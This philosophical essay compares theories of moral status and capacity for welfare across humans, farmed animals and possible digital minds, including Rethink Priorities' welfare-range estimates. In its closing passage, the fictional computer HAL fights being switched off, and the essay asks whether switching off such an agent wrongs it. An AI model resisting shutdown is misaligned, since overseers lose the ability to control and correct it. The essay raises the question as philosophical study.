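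The explanation from luck also seems to prove too much. Lloyd imagines a dog called Romulus who has a human-like mind because of a genetic fluke. Kagan doesn't think Romulus has a lower status just because he nearly had an ordinary dog's mind, and this seems right. But then the defender of modal personhood needs to explain why a being's status should be higher because it could have been a person. Roberts, in *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism*, doubts that anyone can give a reason to think modal personhood matters beyond the bare intuition that it does.

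Lloyd concludes that opponents of unitarianism face a dilemma. If they base status on actual capacities, some impaired humans will have a much lower status than other humans, which most people find unacceptable. If they base it on something else, such as species or what a being could have been, they avoid that result but can't easily explain why such remote facts matter so much. A unitarian who bases equal status on sentience avoids both problems, although infants born without the brain structures needed for consciousness would have no moral standing.

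Unitarians face a milder version of the problem. If a typical human loses more from a toothache than an impaired human does, a unitarian may also have to treat the typical human first. Lloyd thinks this is much less implausible than saying that equal pains count unequally. Non-consequentialists could add that small differences in what is at stake don't justify giving anyone priority.

How much modal personhood helps Kagan depends on how much it raises a being's status. Suppose an impaired human's actual capacities would give them a status of 0.3. Raising this to 0.95 because of what they could have been would make them nearly equal to everyone else, while raising it only to 0.4 would leave them much closer to a dog. Elmore reads Kagan as placing severely disabled humans above animals with similar minds but still below typical adults. Fischer complains that Kagan gives no argument about the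 size of the increase. Kagan rejects the common view that animals hardly matter, but his theory allows someone to come close to it by making the increase very large and having status fall steeply below the level of ordinary adults.

### Ordinary differences between people

If status follows capacity, an ordinary adult with a poor memory should also count slightly less than one with a good memory. Kagan could say such differences are too small to matter in practice, but he recognises that most people reject even a tiny difference in status between ordinary adults.

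Kagan's main answer is that status comes in only a few levels, and that ordinary adults all share one. He supports this with what he calls practical realism, the view that moral rules have to suit the limited knowledge and motivation of those who follow them. We can't reliably detect or act on thousands of grades of status, so he thinks the correct morality doesn't include them. On some moral theories, the claim that there are only a few levels would be literally true and not just a convenient simplification.

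Ouyang objects that status would then depend on who is judging. In his example, a doctor can save only one of two men, Peter and Luka. Peter's continued life would contain 1 unit of value and Luka's 1.05. Humans can't detect any relevant difference between their minds, so both have a status of 1 and the doctor should save Luka. But a visiting alien can detect that Peter's capacities are slightly greater, and on the alien's finer scale Peter's status is 1.1. Peter's life then counts as 1.1 and Luka's as 1.05, so the doctor should save Peter. If practical realism makes both scales literally true, Peter has both statuses at once, which gives the doctor conflicting answers about whom to save.

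Kagan could reply that different communities can need different rules, just as a road with better drivers can have a higher speed limit. That sounds right for rules about how to act, but status was supposed to depend on Peter's own capacities, which don't change when the alien arrives. Better psychological tests could cause the same problem. If people learned to detect and use finer differences, ordinary adults would no longer share a level of status, and Kagan would have to accept the inequality that practical realism was meant to remove.

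A few broad levels also mean large jumps between them, so Floris and Timmer's objection to steep thresholds applies to each step.

### Whether sophistication has value of its own

Kagan's hierarchy depends on sophistication mattering apart from its effects on how a life feels. Shepherd doubts that it does in *The moral status of conscious subjects*. He thinks a mental life has value in itself only if it contains experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure, fear, boredom or frustration. He supports this with Lee's comparison of two worlds. One contains a single creature that experiences nothing but a slight brightness, which it neither likes nor dislikes. The other contains a creature with no experience at all. If the first world seems no better than the second, consciousness without any good or bad feeling has no value in itself.

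Mental sophistication still matters on Shepherd's account, because thought and memory can change what a feeling is like. Watching a loved one suffer is worse than watching a character suffer in a film, even if the two feelings are otherwise similar. He compares a subject to a painter, whose work depends on both her skill and her brushes and colours. Her skill stands for the capacity to feel things as good or bad, and the brushes and colours stand for perception, memory, imagination and the rest of the mind.

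He measures the richness of such a mind by how many kinds of experience it can have, how much it can combine in a single experience, and how well its experiences make sense together over time. He thinks, roughly, that richer minds can have more valuable experiences, and worse ones too. But he doesn't think it is obvious that humans have richer minds than many other animals, since nobody has yet mapped what other animals' experiences are like.

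Shepherd, like Kagan, lets moral status rise with mental richness, but his view need not support Kagan's. If richness matters because it allows better and worse experiences, a unitarian can count those experiences directly when they occur. Multiplying their value again by the richness of the mind that has them would bring back Delon's objection.

The two views differ more clearly when a capacity never affects any experience. Two dogs could have exactly the same feelings from birth to death, even though one has an ability to make long-term plans that stays dormant all its life. Shepherd's account of value gives no reason to think that the life of the dog with this ability contains more value. Kagan's theory seems to give that dog a higher status, so that if both dogs break a leg and suffer equally, its pain counts for more. A defender of Kagan could reply that only abilities a being uses raise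 its status, but those abilities will usually have changed its experiences as well.

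## Differences in capacity for welfare

Unitarians do not multiply anyone's pain by their status, but they can still favour a human over a mouse because the two may not have equal interests. Suppose a human's welfare can range from −50 to 50, and a mouse's only from −5 to 5. Raising the mouse from its worst possible state to its best would add 10 units of welfare, and doing the same for the human would add 100. A unitarian who weighs every unit equally would therefore have ten times as much reason to help the human, without the double counting that critics find in Kagan's theory.

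A being's capacity for welfare is how well and how badly its life can go. Its welfare range is the difference between its best and worst possible states at a given time. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, multiplies welfare range by lifespan to get capacity for welfare. If an animal has half a human's welfare range and lives for 10 years while the human lives for 80, it has one-sixteenth of the human's capacity.

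The "can" in "how well a life can go" needs a fairly narrow meaning. Schukraft suggests counting the normal variation among typical members of a species. Scientists might one day alter a pig's brain so that it felt more pleasure than any creature ever has, but that possibility is irrelevant to how much an ordinary pig would gain from a better pen. Counting only what is possible for a pig inside a cramped crate would also be a mistake, since the crate is what stops its life from going better.

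A large capacity for welfare doesn't by itself give anyone a claim to help. A human who could suffer terribly but has only stubbed a toe may have less at stake than a mouse with a crushed leg. In a later report for Rethink Priorities, Schukraft imagines that pigs and chickens could in principle have feelings from −100 to 100, but that pigs' feelings usually run from −90 to 90 and chickens' only from −10 to 10. A charity would then usually do more good by helping pigs, even though both animals have the same possible range.

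### What theories of welfare imply

Mental sophistication may widen the range of welfare a being can have, depending on what makes a life go well. According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain affect how well a life goes, so planning and reasoning matter only if they make feelings stronger or longer. On this view, a chess player benefits from understanding the game only by enjoying it. Mill's version differs because he thought some pleasures were better in quality than others and that only humans could have the better ones.

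Desire theories say that a life goes well when the one living it gets what they want. Some philosophers infer that humans have a greater capacity for welfare because our desires are more numerous and complex. Schukraft doubts this, since a honeybee might want to visit every flower in a meadow, which would give it a great many desires. It is also unclear that satisfying more desires makes a life better, since an addict who wants a drug every few minutes and always gets it doesn't seem to be living well. And a praying mantis's desire to mate might be stronger than any human desire.

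Objective-list theories give sophisticated minds the clearest advantage. On these theories, things such as friendship, knowledge and virtue are good for us whether or not we enjoy or want them. Octopuses mostly live alone and may never have a friend, and a frog presumably can't become wise.

But this advantage has to be enormous to make animals nearly negligible. Suppose that pleasure and pain can move either a human or a pig between −50 and 50, and that the other goods can add 100 to the human's life and nothing to the pig's. The human's range is then 200 and the pig's is 100, or half as large. For the pig's range to be a hundredth of the human's, the other goods would have to add 9,900 units, nearly 200 times as much as the greatest pleasure. They would also extend only the top of the human's range, so the worst pains would still be equally bad for both. (A list that included bad things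 such as betrayal could extend the bottom too.)

One could also apply different theories of welfare to different species, and say that free flight is good in itself for a bird but not for a fish. Schukraft thinks it is simpler to apply one theory to all species. Flight seems good for birds because it lets them find food, escape predators and mate, and swimming does the same for fish.

Faria (2024), reviewing Višak's book *Capacity for Welfare Across Species* (2022), describes the prevailing view among philosophers as the view that species with greater cognitive or emotional abilities have a greater capacity for welfare. Višak argues that all species have the same capacity. In earlier work, she made an argument about fairness similar to Kagan's. If a mouse has a welfare level of 9 out of a possible 10 and a human has 10 out of a possible 100, anyone who gives priority to the worse off should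 help the mouse first, even though it is doing almost as well as a mouse can. Kagan avoids this result by giving the mouse a lower status. Višak does so by rejecting any theory on which the mouse's best possible life is so much worse than the human's.

Višak's solution lets us keep both equal status and priority for the worse off. But it seems to infer how well a mouse's life can go from a view about how to distribute help. If a mouse's welfare depends only on pleasure, and its greatest pleasure is mild, then its capacity for welfare is limited whichever principle of fairness we accept.

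### How Rethink Priorities estimates welfare ranges

Between 2021 and 2023, Rethink Priorities tried to put numbers on the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species, so that charities could compare helping hens with helping people. The researchers worked in six steps:

1. They assumed that hedonism is true, that equal amounts of welfare count equally, and that the human range is 1. They took the top of the human range to be the average welfare of a person in full health, which is well below the most intense pleasure a human can feel.
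2. They considered what good and bad feelings might be for, such as telling an animal what matters, letting it weigh hunger against danger, or helping it to learn. They then listed about 100 traits that might go with stronger feelings if one of these theories is true. One is reversal learning, the ability to drop a habit when it stops bringing a reward. Others include parental care and having a concept of oneself.
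3. They searched the scientific literature for evidence that each species has each trait, and recorded "unknown" where they found none.
4. They built several models for turning traits into a welfare range, and combined them by drawing many random values from each.
5. They made a partial adjustment for how fast an animal's experience might run. Some animals can see a light flickering at speeds that make it look steady to us, and may fit more experience into each second.
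6. They reduced the results to allow for the chance that the species isn't sentient.

The simplest model adds up traits, so a species with more of them gets a wider welfare range. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, says this model contributes most of the final estimates. He also describes a model based on the number and density of neurons, and an "Equality Model" that gives every species the same range. Rethink Priorities left the Equality Model out of the figures it published in 2023 because critics could have accused it of biasing the results in favour of animals.

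### The published estimates

These are the 2023 figures for four of the species. The last column gives the interval that holds 90 per cent of the probability in the researchers' models.

| Species | Median | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

The median for chickens means roughly that a chicken's best and worst feelings are a third as intense as a human's, after a discount for the chance that it feels nothing. It doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person, because it leaves out lifespan and everything else that might make killing a person worse.

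A charity might use the figures to compare helping hens with helping people. Suppose a hen's range is a tenth of a human's, running from −5 to 5 instead of −50 to 50. If hens average −2.5 in cages and −1.25 in barns, moving a hen to a barn is worth 1.25 units a year. A year in full health is worth 50 units to a human, so moving 40 hens for a year would do as much good as giving someone an extra healthy year. With the published median of 0.332 instead of a tenth, about 12 hens would be enough.

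The result also depends on where the neutral point lies. Suppose hens could suffer much more than they could enjoy, so that their range was still 10 units long but ran from −9 to 1. Moving a hen from halfway down the negative part to a quarter of the way down would then be worth 2.25 units, and about 22 hens would match the healthy year.

The intervals are so wide that the order of the species is uncertain. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* lists both averages and medians from a version of the calculation that includes neuron counts. The medians are almost the same as the published ones, with salmon above shrimp. But the average is higher for shrimp (0.19) than for salmon (0.136), because it is raised by a small chance that shrimp have a very wide welfare range. A charity that wants to do the most good on average would therefore rank shrimp above salmon, unlike one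 that uses the medians.

The low figure for salmon also partly reflects doubt about whether salmon feel anything. The same source gives them an average probability of sentience of 0.451. Dividing 0.136 by that probability gives an average range of about 0.3 if salmon are sentient, assuming the two estimates are independent. A commenter on the 2023 estimates noticed that the researchers had given salmon and carp the starting probability they used for crabs, which may have biased the results against fish. Rethink Priorities suspects that fish scored lower than pigs and chickens largely because scientists have studied fish less.

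The researchers have more confidence in broad claims than in the exact numbers. If hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, they think it about 65 per cent likely that humans and the farmed vertebrates they studied have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of each other. They think it 60 per cent likely that the invertebrates' ranges are within a factor of a hundred of those vertebrates' ranges.

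The team later turned the project into a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*. Fischer writes in *New Open Access Book* that the basic method stayed the same but the estimates changed. The average fell from 0.48 to about 0.44 for pigs, but rose from 0.33 to about 0.40 for chickens and from 0.19 to about 0.27 for shrimp. Fischer still defends the project's main conclusion, that many farmed animals can probably feel pain that isn't much less intense than the worst human pain.

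### What drives the results

Hedonism makes a large difference, because under it art, friendship and planning widen the human range only if they make feelings more intense. Rethink Priorities thinks rejecting hedonism might reduce the animals' figures by about two-thirds, but not much more. One commenter objected that the reduction could be far larger for someone who highly values freedom, achievement or life itself and doubts that animals can have these goods. Fischer replied that even if such goods made the human range a hundred times wider than any animal's, campaigns to persuade companies to treat animals better would still look very good in many comparisons. That may be right, since these campaigns can affect huge numbers of animals, but it doesn't help to decide between one human and one pig.

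How the model combines traits matters at least as much. Suppose humans have all 48 traits on a list. Chickens have 24 of them and lack 12, and nobody has looked for the other 12 in chickens. The table uses these invented numbers to show how the chicken's range changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Chicken's range (human = 1) |
|---|---|
| Every trait adds the same amount, and unknown traits count as absent | 0.50 |
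| As above, but chickens turn out to have half of the unknown traits | 0.63 |
| As in the first row, but one trait that chickens lack counts ten times | 0.42 |
| As in the first row, but each trait multiplies the range by 1.1 | 0.10 |

Assuming that traits multiply each other's effects changes the answer much more than filling in the missing evidence does. But as Brobin points out, no experiment has shown whether traits add or multiply. He also objects to treating traits as simply present or absent. Shrimp and bonobos are both social, for example, but bonobos probably have much more complex social lives. He suspects that a list of 5,000 traits would favour sophisticated animals more than a list of 48 would, because these animals probably have many more narrow abilities.

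The evidence also has many gaps. Rethink Priorities found that scientists rarely have evidence that an animal lacks a trait, and that emotional traits are among those they know least about. Knowing about emotional traits would help most in estimating how intensely an animal feels.

Counting neurons would avoid some of these choices, but someone still has to decide how the range grows with the count. In a comment on Brobin's post, Vasco Grilo made the range proportional to the number of neurons raised to a power, and considered powers from 0 to 2 reasonable. If an animal has a thousandth as many neurons as a human, a power of 0 gives it a range of 1, a power of 1 gives it 0.001, and a power of 2 gives it 0.000001. Grilo found that a power of 0.188 fits the estimates in Fischer's book fairly well, which would give the animal a range of about 0.27. Brobin also points out that many neurons may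 have nothing to do with feeling.

Fischer accepted all of Brobin's criticisms. He replied that some corrections would raise the estimates and others would lower them. He wrote, "The models are toy models; no one should trust them on their own." He thinks they make sense only alongside a more general argument that, if hedonism is true, we should expect small differences between species, and anyone who claims a large difference has to justify it.

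The estimates seem to depend heavily on this default. The evidence gives little reason to change one's mind, whether one starts by assuming that a shrimp probably feels ten thousand times less than a human or that the two are nearly equal. Rethink Priorities argues that equal ranges shouldn't be surprising if hedonism is true, because several theories of what feelings do are compatible with equality. It doesn't claim to have shown that the ranges are equal. Fischer is right that low confidence in these estimates isn't a reason for high confidence in much lower ones. But if there is a reason to expect intensity to rise with mental sophistication, the burden of proof shifts.

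### Sophistication and intensity

Singer thinks a human dying of cancer is likely to suffer more than a mouse would, because humans anticipate more, remember more and know more about what is happening to them. But understanding can also make pain easier to bear. Someone having a painful medical procedure usually knows why it is necessary and that it will end soon, but, as Schukraft notes, a dog at the vet knows neither.

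These examples are about how much a being actually suffers, while the welfare range concerns how much it could suffer. Understanding might make most human pains milder but the worst ones worse, since a prisoner who knows that no rescue is coming can't take comfort in hope. Schukraft thinks that combined physical and emotional torture can probably cause more suffering than physical torture alone. This is a good reason to expect that emotional complexity widens the range somewhat, though it doesn't show by how much. Rethink Priorities suggests that human abilities may mostly add variety to our feelings, which matters to a hedonist only if it makes the feelings more intense.

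Some people suspect that pain is worse for simpler animals because it takes up all their attention. A person with a mild headache can distract themselves with a book, while an animal with less to think about may have nothing to distract it. But this difference should shrink as pain gets worse because, as a commenter on the 2023 estimates observed, the most severe pains by definition take up nearly all of a sufferer's attention.

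Another argument that simpler animals have stronger feelings is based on learning. Pain teaches animals what to avoid, and less clever animals may need more intense pain to learn the same lesson. Schukraft suggests that humans might therefore typically have the least intense pain of any animal. This is possible, but slow learners could also have evolved to remember each pain for longer, without it hurting more.

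Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, has explored the idea that a few active pain neurons could feel like the worst thing in the world to a tiny brain. Schukraft replies that this would be true only if the intensity of pain depended on the *proportion* of pain neurons that are active, and if small brains were more likely to have a high proportion active at once. He found little evidence for either condition. He adds that an animal that felt only extreme pain and pleasure would be too distracted to make good decisions.

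Schukraft also argues against the opposite view, which the activist Matt Ball expressed by saying that an insect's most intense sensation would be "the palest hint of a feeling". Feelings that faint seem too weak to make an animal flee or mate, so it is hard to see why evolution would have produced them. One could answer that only relative strength matters. If all of an insect's feelings lay between −0.1 and 0.1, it could still avoid a feeling of −0.1 more urgently than one of −0.05. Schukraft finds this hard to accept, because more intense feelings normally motivate more strongly. We would think something was wrong with a person who went to desperate lengths to avoid a mild pain.

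His reply gives some reason to doubt that all insect feelings are faint, if insects feel anything. But it relies on a link between intensity and motivation that we know mainly from humans. If an insect's motivation does depend only on the relative strength of its feelings, an insect with faint feelings could behave exactly like one with intense feelings, and we couldn't tell them apart by watching them.

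Some influences on pain may have little to do with sophistication. Barbara Finlay and Supriya Syal propose that humans and other highly social animals evolved to feel more pain because showing distress brings help. On this view, human childbirth hurts so much because cries bring help, not because babies have large heads. Marmosets have an even tighter fit between head and pelvis. Predators prefer injured victims, so prey animals may instead have evolved to hide their pain or to feel less of it.

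The same mild stimulus can cause intense pain in one person and be barely noticeable to another, even in a laboratory. There is some evidence that gamma oscillations, a type of rhythmic brain activity, vary with pain intensity in humans and other mammals, but Schukraft found no good measure that works across species. He concluded that it is more reasonable to think that humans and other mammals have roughly the same range of intensity than that humans have a much wider one, because mammals' emotional systems are so similar. He was less sure about other animals, and in a summary of the work he called the whole area "admittedly quite speculative".

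The link between mental sophistication and the intensity of experience is too uncertain to show that a human's pain is usually much worse than a pig's, or that the two are equal. The comparison is even harder for artificial systems, and Fischer considers the problem basically intractable for them if hedonism is true.

### Comparing one animal with another

Comparing welfare is difficult even between members of the same species. Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, describes two otters she used to work with, Sneezy and Paddy. Suppose each gets some yabbies (small Australian crayfish), and researchers combine each otter's calls and changes in heart rate into a single score. Paddy scores 200 and Sneezy 100. Paddy may enjoy her yabbies more, or Sneezy may enjoy his just as much but show it less.

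Paddy's score could come from 10 units of enjoyment with 20 points of reaction per unit. Sneezy's could come from 5 units with 20 points each, 10 units with 10 points each, or 20 units with 5 points each, and all three fit the data. Browning calls this a problem of underdetermination, because we observe only the reactions, which depend on both what an animal feels and how strongly it shows it. This is a practical version of Brophy's worry that nothing joins separate subjects. Researchers can place each otter on its own scale, but they have no formula for converting one otter's units into the other's.

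Browning says that to compare how much two otters are enjoying themselves, we have to assume that they are alike in some way. If Paddy's reaction scores 200 and Sneezy's scores 100, we could assume that otters react equally strongly to equal enjoyment, which would mean Paddy is enjoying herself twice as much. Or we could assume that their greatest pleasures are equally intense. If Paddy's highest possible score is 400 and Sneezy's is 200, each is halfway to the top, so they are enjoying themselves equally. Either assumption might be reasonable for two otters.

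Such assumptions become riskier when the animals are less alike. Browning imagines a zoo manager who can afford either new logs for ten lungfish or a heated rock for a lion. Lions and lungfish have different bodies and behave differently, and their lineages split very long ago, so there is much less reason to think that they express the same feelings to the same degree. Assuming that their greatest pleasures are equally intense takes equal ranges for granted, which is also the fault of the 0-to-1 rule and the Equality Model.

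Rethink Priorities' method infers intensity from an animal's traits rather than directly from how strongly it reacts, but it faces a similar problem. The method depends on a relationship between traits and intensity, and the researchers admit that they have no independent way to check the accuracy of their estimates.

The evidence still has some use. Browning thinks every available method is imperfect and that the best one depends on the decision. She expects a better understanding of the biology of sentience to help. Researchers can also separate the most doubtful step, adjusting for differences in how intensely species can feel, from the rest of the analysis. According to Welfare Footprint's *Frequently asked questions*, this step is optional, and no current method gives direct access to feelings. Keeping it separate lets readers see how much of a conclusion depends on what happens to the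 animals and how much on a guess about their capacity.

### Having a level of welfare

So far, capacity has mattered only for how much a being can gain or lose. Many philosophers also use it to explain why a being has moral standing at all. On this view, we owe something to a mouse and nothing to a rock because only the mouse's life can go well or badly. But if capacity for welfare gives the mouse its standing, a being with more capacity might seem to count for more. Van der Deijl (2025), in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, argues that standing comes from having a level of welfare, not a capacity for it.

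In one thought experiment, an illness has left a woman called Constanze in a permanently neutral state. She is conscious, but she can't feel pleasure, and her experiences have no value for her on balance. If a treatment could restore her ability to enjoy life, we would clearly wrong her by withholding it for no good reason. So she has moral standing, even though she can't have good experiences in her present state.

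A defender of capacities could answer that Constanze still has a more remote capacity to enjoy life, since she could enjoy it after treatment. But a frozen embryo also has a remote capacity to enjoy life, and van der Deijl wants a theory on which only conscious beings have standing. Standing is all-or-nothing, he says, so a theory based on capacities would need a cutoff for how remote a capacity can be, and he can find no good reason to choose any particular one.

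One might define an individual's capacity for welfare by what their own brain can do. Van der Deijl tests this idea with a hypothetical patient, El, who has to stay conscious during an operation. A drug could temporarily stop her brain from making any experience feel good or bad. Or surgeons could remove the parts of her brain that do this and later put them back in exactly the same state. Her experiences would be identical either way, so it is hard to believe that she would keep her standing with the drug but lose it with the surgery.

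Van der Deijl also considers someone called Peaks, whose wonderful and horrible experiences cancel out exactly. Peaks obviously has moral standing, so standing can't depend on whether being conscious is good for someone overall. He concludes that it depends on having some level of welfare, even if that level is zero. It is neither good nor bad to be Constanze, so her welfare level is zero. A rock has no welfare level at all, in the same way that a number has no temperature, not even zero degrees.

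This seems right about Constanze and El, but they have pasts and possible futures that contain good and bad experiences, and these may be why we care about them. A harder case is a creature that only ever sees blue and never minds or enjoys it. Van der Deijl thinks such creatures have moral standing too. If we could either give one of them a happy life or make an unconscious robot conscious and happy, he thinks choosing the robot would be unfair to the creature. That is plausible, but only if the creature can benefit. If nothing could ever make its life better or worse, it is hard to see what its moral standing would require of anyone.

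If van der Deijl is right, the argument for hierarchy loses one of its starting points. Kagan's presumption requires the features underlying moral standing to come in degrees, but having a level of welfare doesn't come in degrees. Someone with a welfare level of 80 is better off than someone with a level of 2, but doesn't have a level of welfare to any greater extent. Even if higher levels did bring higher status, the happy would then have higher status than the miserable, which nobody wants.

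Van der Deijl's argument is less effective against someone who ranks beings by the size of their capacity for welfare. The degrees he discusses concern how remote a capacity is, such as whether someone could enjoy life now or only after treatment. A mouse can feel pleasure and pain now, just as a human can, even if its range is much smaller. A hierarchical theorist could therefore accept van der Deijl's account of why beings have standing and still claim that a wider range gives a being higher status. But the theorist would have to defend that claim separately, because it would not follow from that account.

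Capacity would still matter for deciding whom to help. Suppose two patients are both at zero welfare, and a single dose of medicine could raise one to 50 or the other to 5. Although they have equal standing, a unitarian who wants to do the most good will treat the first. If the second patient were instead at −5 and the dose would bring it to zero, while the first would gain only 3, the second should get the dose, despite its much narrower welfare range.

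## Minds more sophisticated than human minds

If a human matters more than a mouse because the human has a more sophisticated mind, then a being whose mind exceeded ours by the same margin would matter more than a human. Such a being might be a conscious computer program or a person with an enhanced brain. It might matter more because it had more to gain and lose than we do, in which case a unitarian would often have to put it first, or because it had a higher moral status.

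### Gaining more from the same resources

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that gains enormously more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. If a meal is worth 5 units of welfare to a hungry human and 500 to the monster, a utilitarian has to give the monster that meal and then the next one. Nozick thought this would end with all of us "in the monster's maw".

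The monster gets every meal even if its status is no higher than ours, because each unit of welfare counts equally, whoever has it. So a unitarian who wants to do the most good can't protect humans by insisting that they and the monster have equal status.

Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human life. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that conscious computer programs could still be "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more welfare than humans do from the same resources.

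Part of their case rests on energy use and speed. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life. A program on fast hardware might also have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. If the length of a life is measured by how long it seems to the one living it, a year of electricity could be worth far more to that program than a year of food is to a person.

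They also suggest, more speculatively, that digital minds could feel pleasures stronger than any human pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but no single meal or mating improves those chances by nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, and an engineer designing a digital mind could remove this imbalance. Like Schukraft's reply about insects, this argument assumes that stronger motivation comes with more intense feeling, which is uncertain for minds very different from ours.

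Little of this requires a sophisticated mind. A simple program in constant bliss would be a super-beneficiary if hedonism is true. On some preference theories, a program that wanted only that at least fourteen stars exist would be one too. Sophistication matters most on objective-list theories, where a digital mind could have more knowledge, deeper friendships and more elaborate achievements than any human. Anyone who says that such goods give humans a much greater capacity for welfare than pigs would have to say that they give this digital mind a much greater capacity than humans.

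Shulman and Bostrom also count the ease of copying software as one way to become a super-beneficiary. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this confuses individuals with groups. A million digital minds might have a stronger combined claim than one human even if each had less to gain than the human. Their numbers would matter to anyone who adds up welfare, but that wouldn't mean any one of them matters more than a person.

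A better argument against ranking humans highest concerns the size of minds. If a mind that takes ten times the resources of a human mind to run can have twenty times as much welfare, a few giant minds would produce more welfare than many human-sized ones using the same resources. If it can have only five times as much, smaller minds would produce more, and perhaps tiny ones would produce the most. Human-sized minds would come out best only if welfare grew faster than resources up to about our size and more slowly beyond it, which Shulman and Bostrom think would be a suspicious coincidence. But they are comparing welfare per unit of resources, and a mind with only five times our welfare would still have more to lose than any one of us.

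Part of the problem remains even if we reject utilitarianism. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to sacrifice a person may still think public money should go where the need or benefit is greatest. If digital minds were equally entitled to a basic income and could copy themselves quickly, equal payments might soon be too small to keep a human alive.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives 99.99 per cent of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. Utilitarians would lose almost nothing. Humans could do very well if digital minds made the world rich enough, because 0.01 per cent of a millionfold increase would be a hundred times what we have now. But this works only when there is a great deal to divide. If a human and a super-beneficiary both needed the only dose of a painkiller, someone would still have to decide whose relief mattered more.

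### A status above persons

The hierarchical view gives more sophisticated beings a further advantage. If a human has a status of 1 and a mouse has a status of 0.02, the human's status is 50 times the mouse's. A being that far above humans would have a status of 50. Its mild headache, a pain of size 1, would count for 50 and so take priority over a human's broken leg, a pain of size 10 that would count for 10.

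Kagan accepts that beings could have a higher status than ours. According to Shulman and Bostrom, his reason is that the psychological capacities that give humans their status could exist to a superhuman degree. He is consistent in accepting this, and his proposal that status has only a few levels still allows for a level above ours.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that any being could have a higher moral status than a person. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, quotes him as holding that anyone with the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral status. For Buchanan, a person is roughly a being that can reason about what to do, answer for its actions and hold others to account. On his view, enhancing these abilities in a sheep could turn it into a person and raise its status, but enhancing them in a person would make that person more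 able without raising their status.

This is the idea of a range property again, with no upper end to the range. Agar replies with the philosopher Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. Above a strong threshold, no improvement affects status, while above a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. A language school uses weak thresholds when it puts students with somewhat different abilities in the same intermediate class but moves the best ones to an advanced class. If personhood is a weak threshold, all existing persons could be equals and a vastly superior mind could still have a higher status.

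Agar reports Jeff McMahan's view that a being could rank above persons even if persons are inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them for the greater good. McMahan argues that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people would allow the sacrifice of a few workers at a nuclear plant if nothing else could save a whole town. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person to save 10,000 others, but not to save fewer. It would be wrong to kill a being with a higher status even to save 10,000 persons.

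A higher status of this kind needn't make the being's headaches more important. McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, notes that people are generally ambivalent about whether the reason not to make an individual suffer is weaker when its status is lower. If status affects only how wrong it is to kill, a painkiller should still go to whoever is in worse pain.

Buchanan's most difficult challenge to the idea of a moral status above that of persons is that nobody can describe what would give a being that status. We can easily imagine someone who reads a dictionary in minutes, but not how that would give them a new kind of moral claim. Agar thinks we should expect this, because if a higher status depends on a form of reasoning we lack, we couldn't fully understand that reasoning without being able to do it ourselves. He suggests we defer to beings who reason better than we do, much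 as he accepts on the authority of mathematicians that 0.999 recurring equals 1.

He offers an inductive argument to predict what they would say. Rocks, sentient animals and persons already have three different statuses, and practical reasoning can improve without limit, so there is probably a fourth status above ours. But a unitarian doesn't accept that persons rank above other sentient animals, and saying that a rock has zero status just means it has no standing. That leaves the argument with very little evidence. Also, even if a capacity has no limit, there need not be another threshold, just as there need not be a second voting age.

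Deferring to superior minds is also problematic because they would have a stake in the judgment. Agar specifies that they would be sincere, but many people who sincerely believed in their own superiority have been wrong.

### Whether the ceiling is principled

There is a principled case that moral status stops rising once a being is a person. When a being can understand reasons, we owe it a different kind of treatment. We should try to persuade it rather than manipulate it, and we can hold it responsible for what it does. We would owe the same treatment to a being that understood reasons much better than we do, and it is hard to see what further kind of treatment its extra ability would call for.

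However, this argument for a ceiling is much less useful for ranking the beings below it. If what matters is whether a being can respond to reasons at all, the argument gives no basis for ranking a dog above a mouse, since neither can do so in Buchanan's sense. Someone who says that status rises with intelligence from mouse to dog to human, and then stops, is relying on differences of degree below humans and a difference of kind above them. Without a separate reason for each, the ceiling looks like one that humans chose in their own favor.

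The two-level view, on which persons rank above all other sentient beings, is more consistent, but it has the familiar difficulty with infants. It also may not rule out a status above that of ordinary persons. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* argues that people who base status on the respect due to persons are committed to giving radically enhanced persons a higher status. Unitarians have a simpler answer, because they hold that status is equal from the mouse upwards, so greater sophistication doesn't raise it. But they still have to deal with super-beneficiaries.

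Agar thinks that if superior beings are possible, it would be wrong to create them, because their needs would take precedence over ours and we have no duty to bring those needs into existence. He assumes they would treat us exactly as our lower status deserved, but expects that this could include using us in medical experiments.

This depends on why it is wrong to experiment on unwilling people now. If it is wrong because they can reason, the arrival of superior beings would change nothing. If it is wrong because nobody has a higher status than they do, we would lose our protection as soon as beings of higher status existed. Agar favours the second explanation because he thinks it is permissible to use monkeys for the benefit of humans, but a unitarian would reject that comparison. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) is sympathetic to the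 claim that beings of higher status are possible but disputes Agar's conclusion that creating them would be wrong.

### Agents that feel nothing

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL runs a spaceship, makes plans and fights to avoid being switched off. Suppose HAL feels nothing. Singer would say that HAL has no interests, so switching it off doesn't wrong it. On Kagan's theory, agency helps determine moral status, and Shulman and Bostrom cite his book when discussing views that allow moral standing without consciousness. If HAL wants to complete its mission and acts on that desire, switching it off frustrates that desire even though HAL feels nothing.

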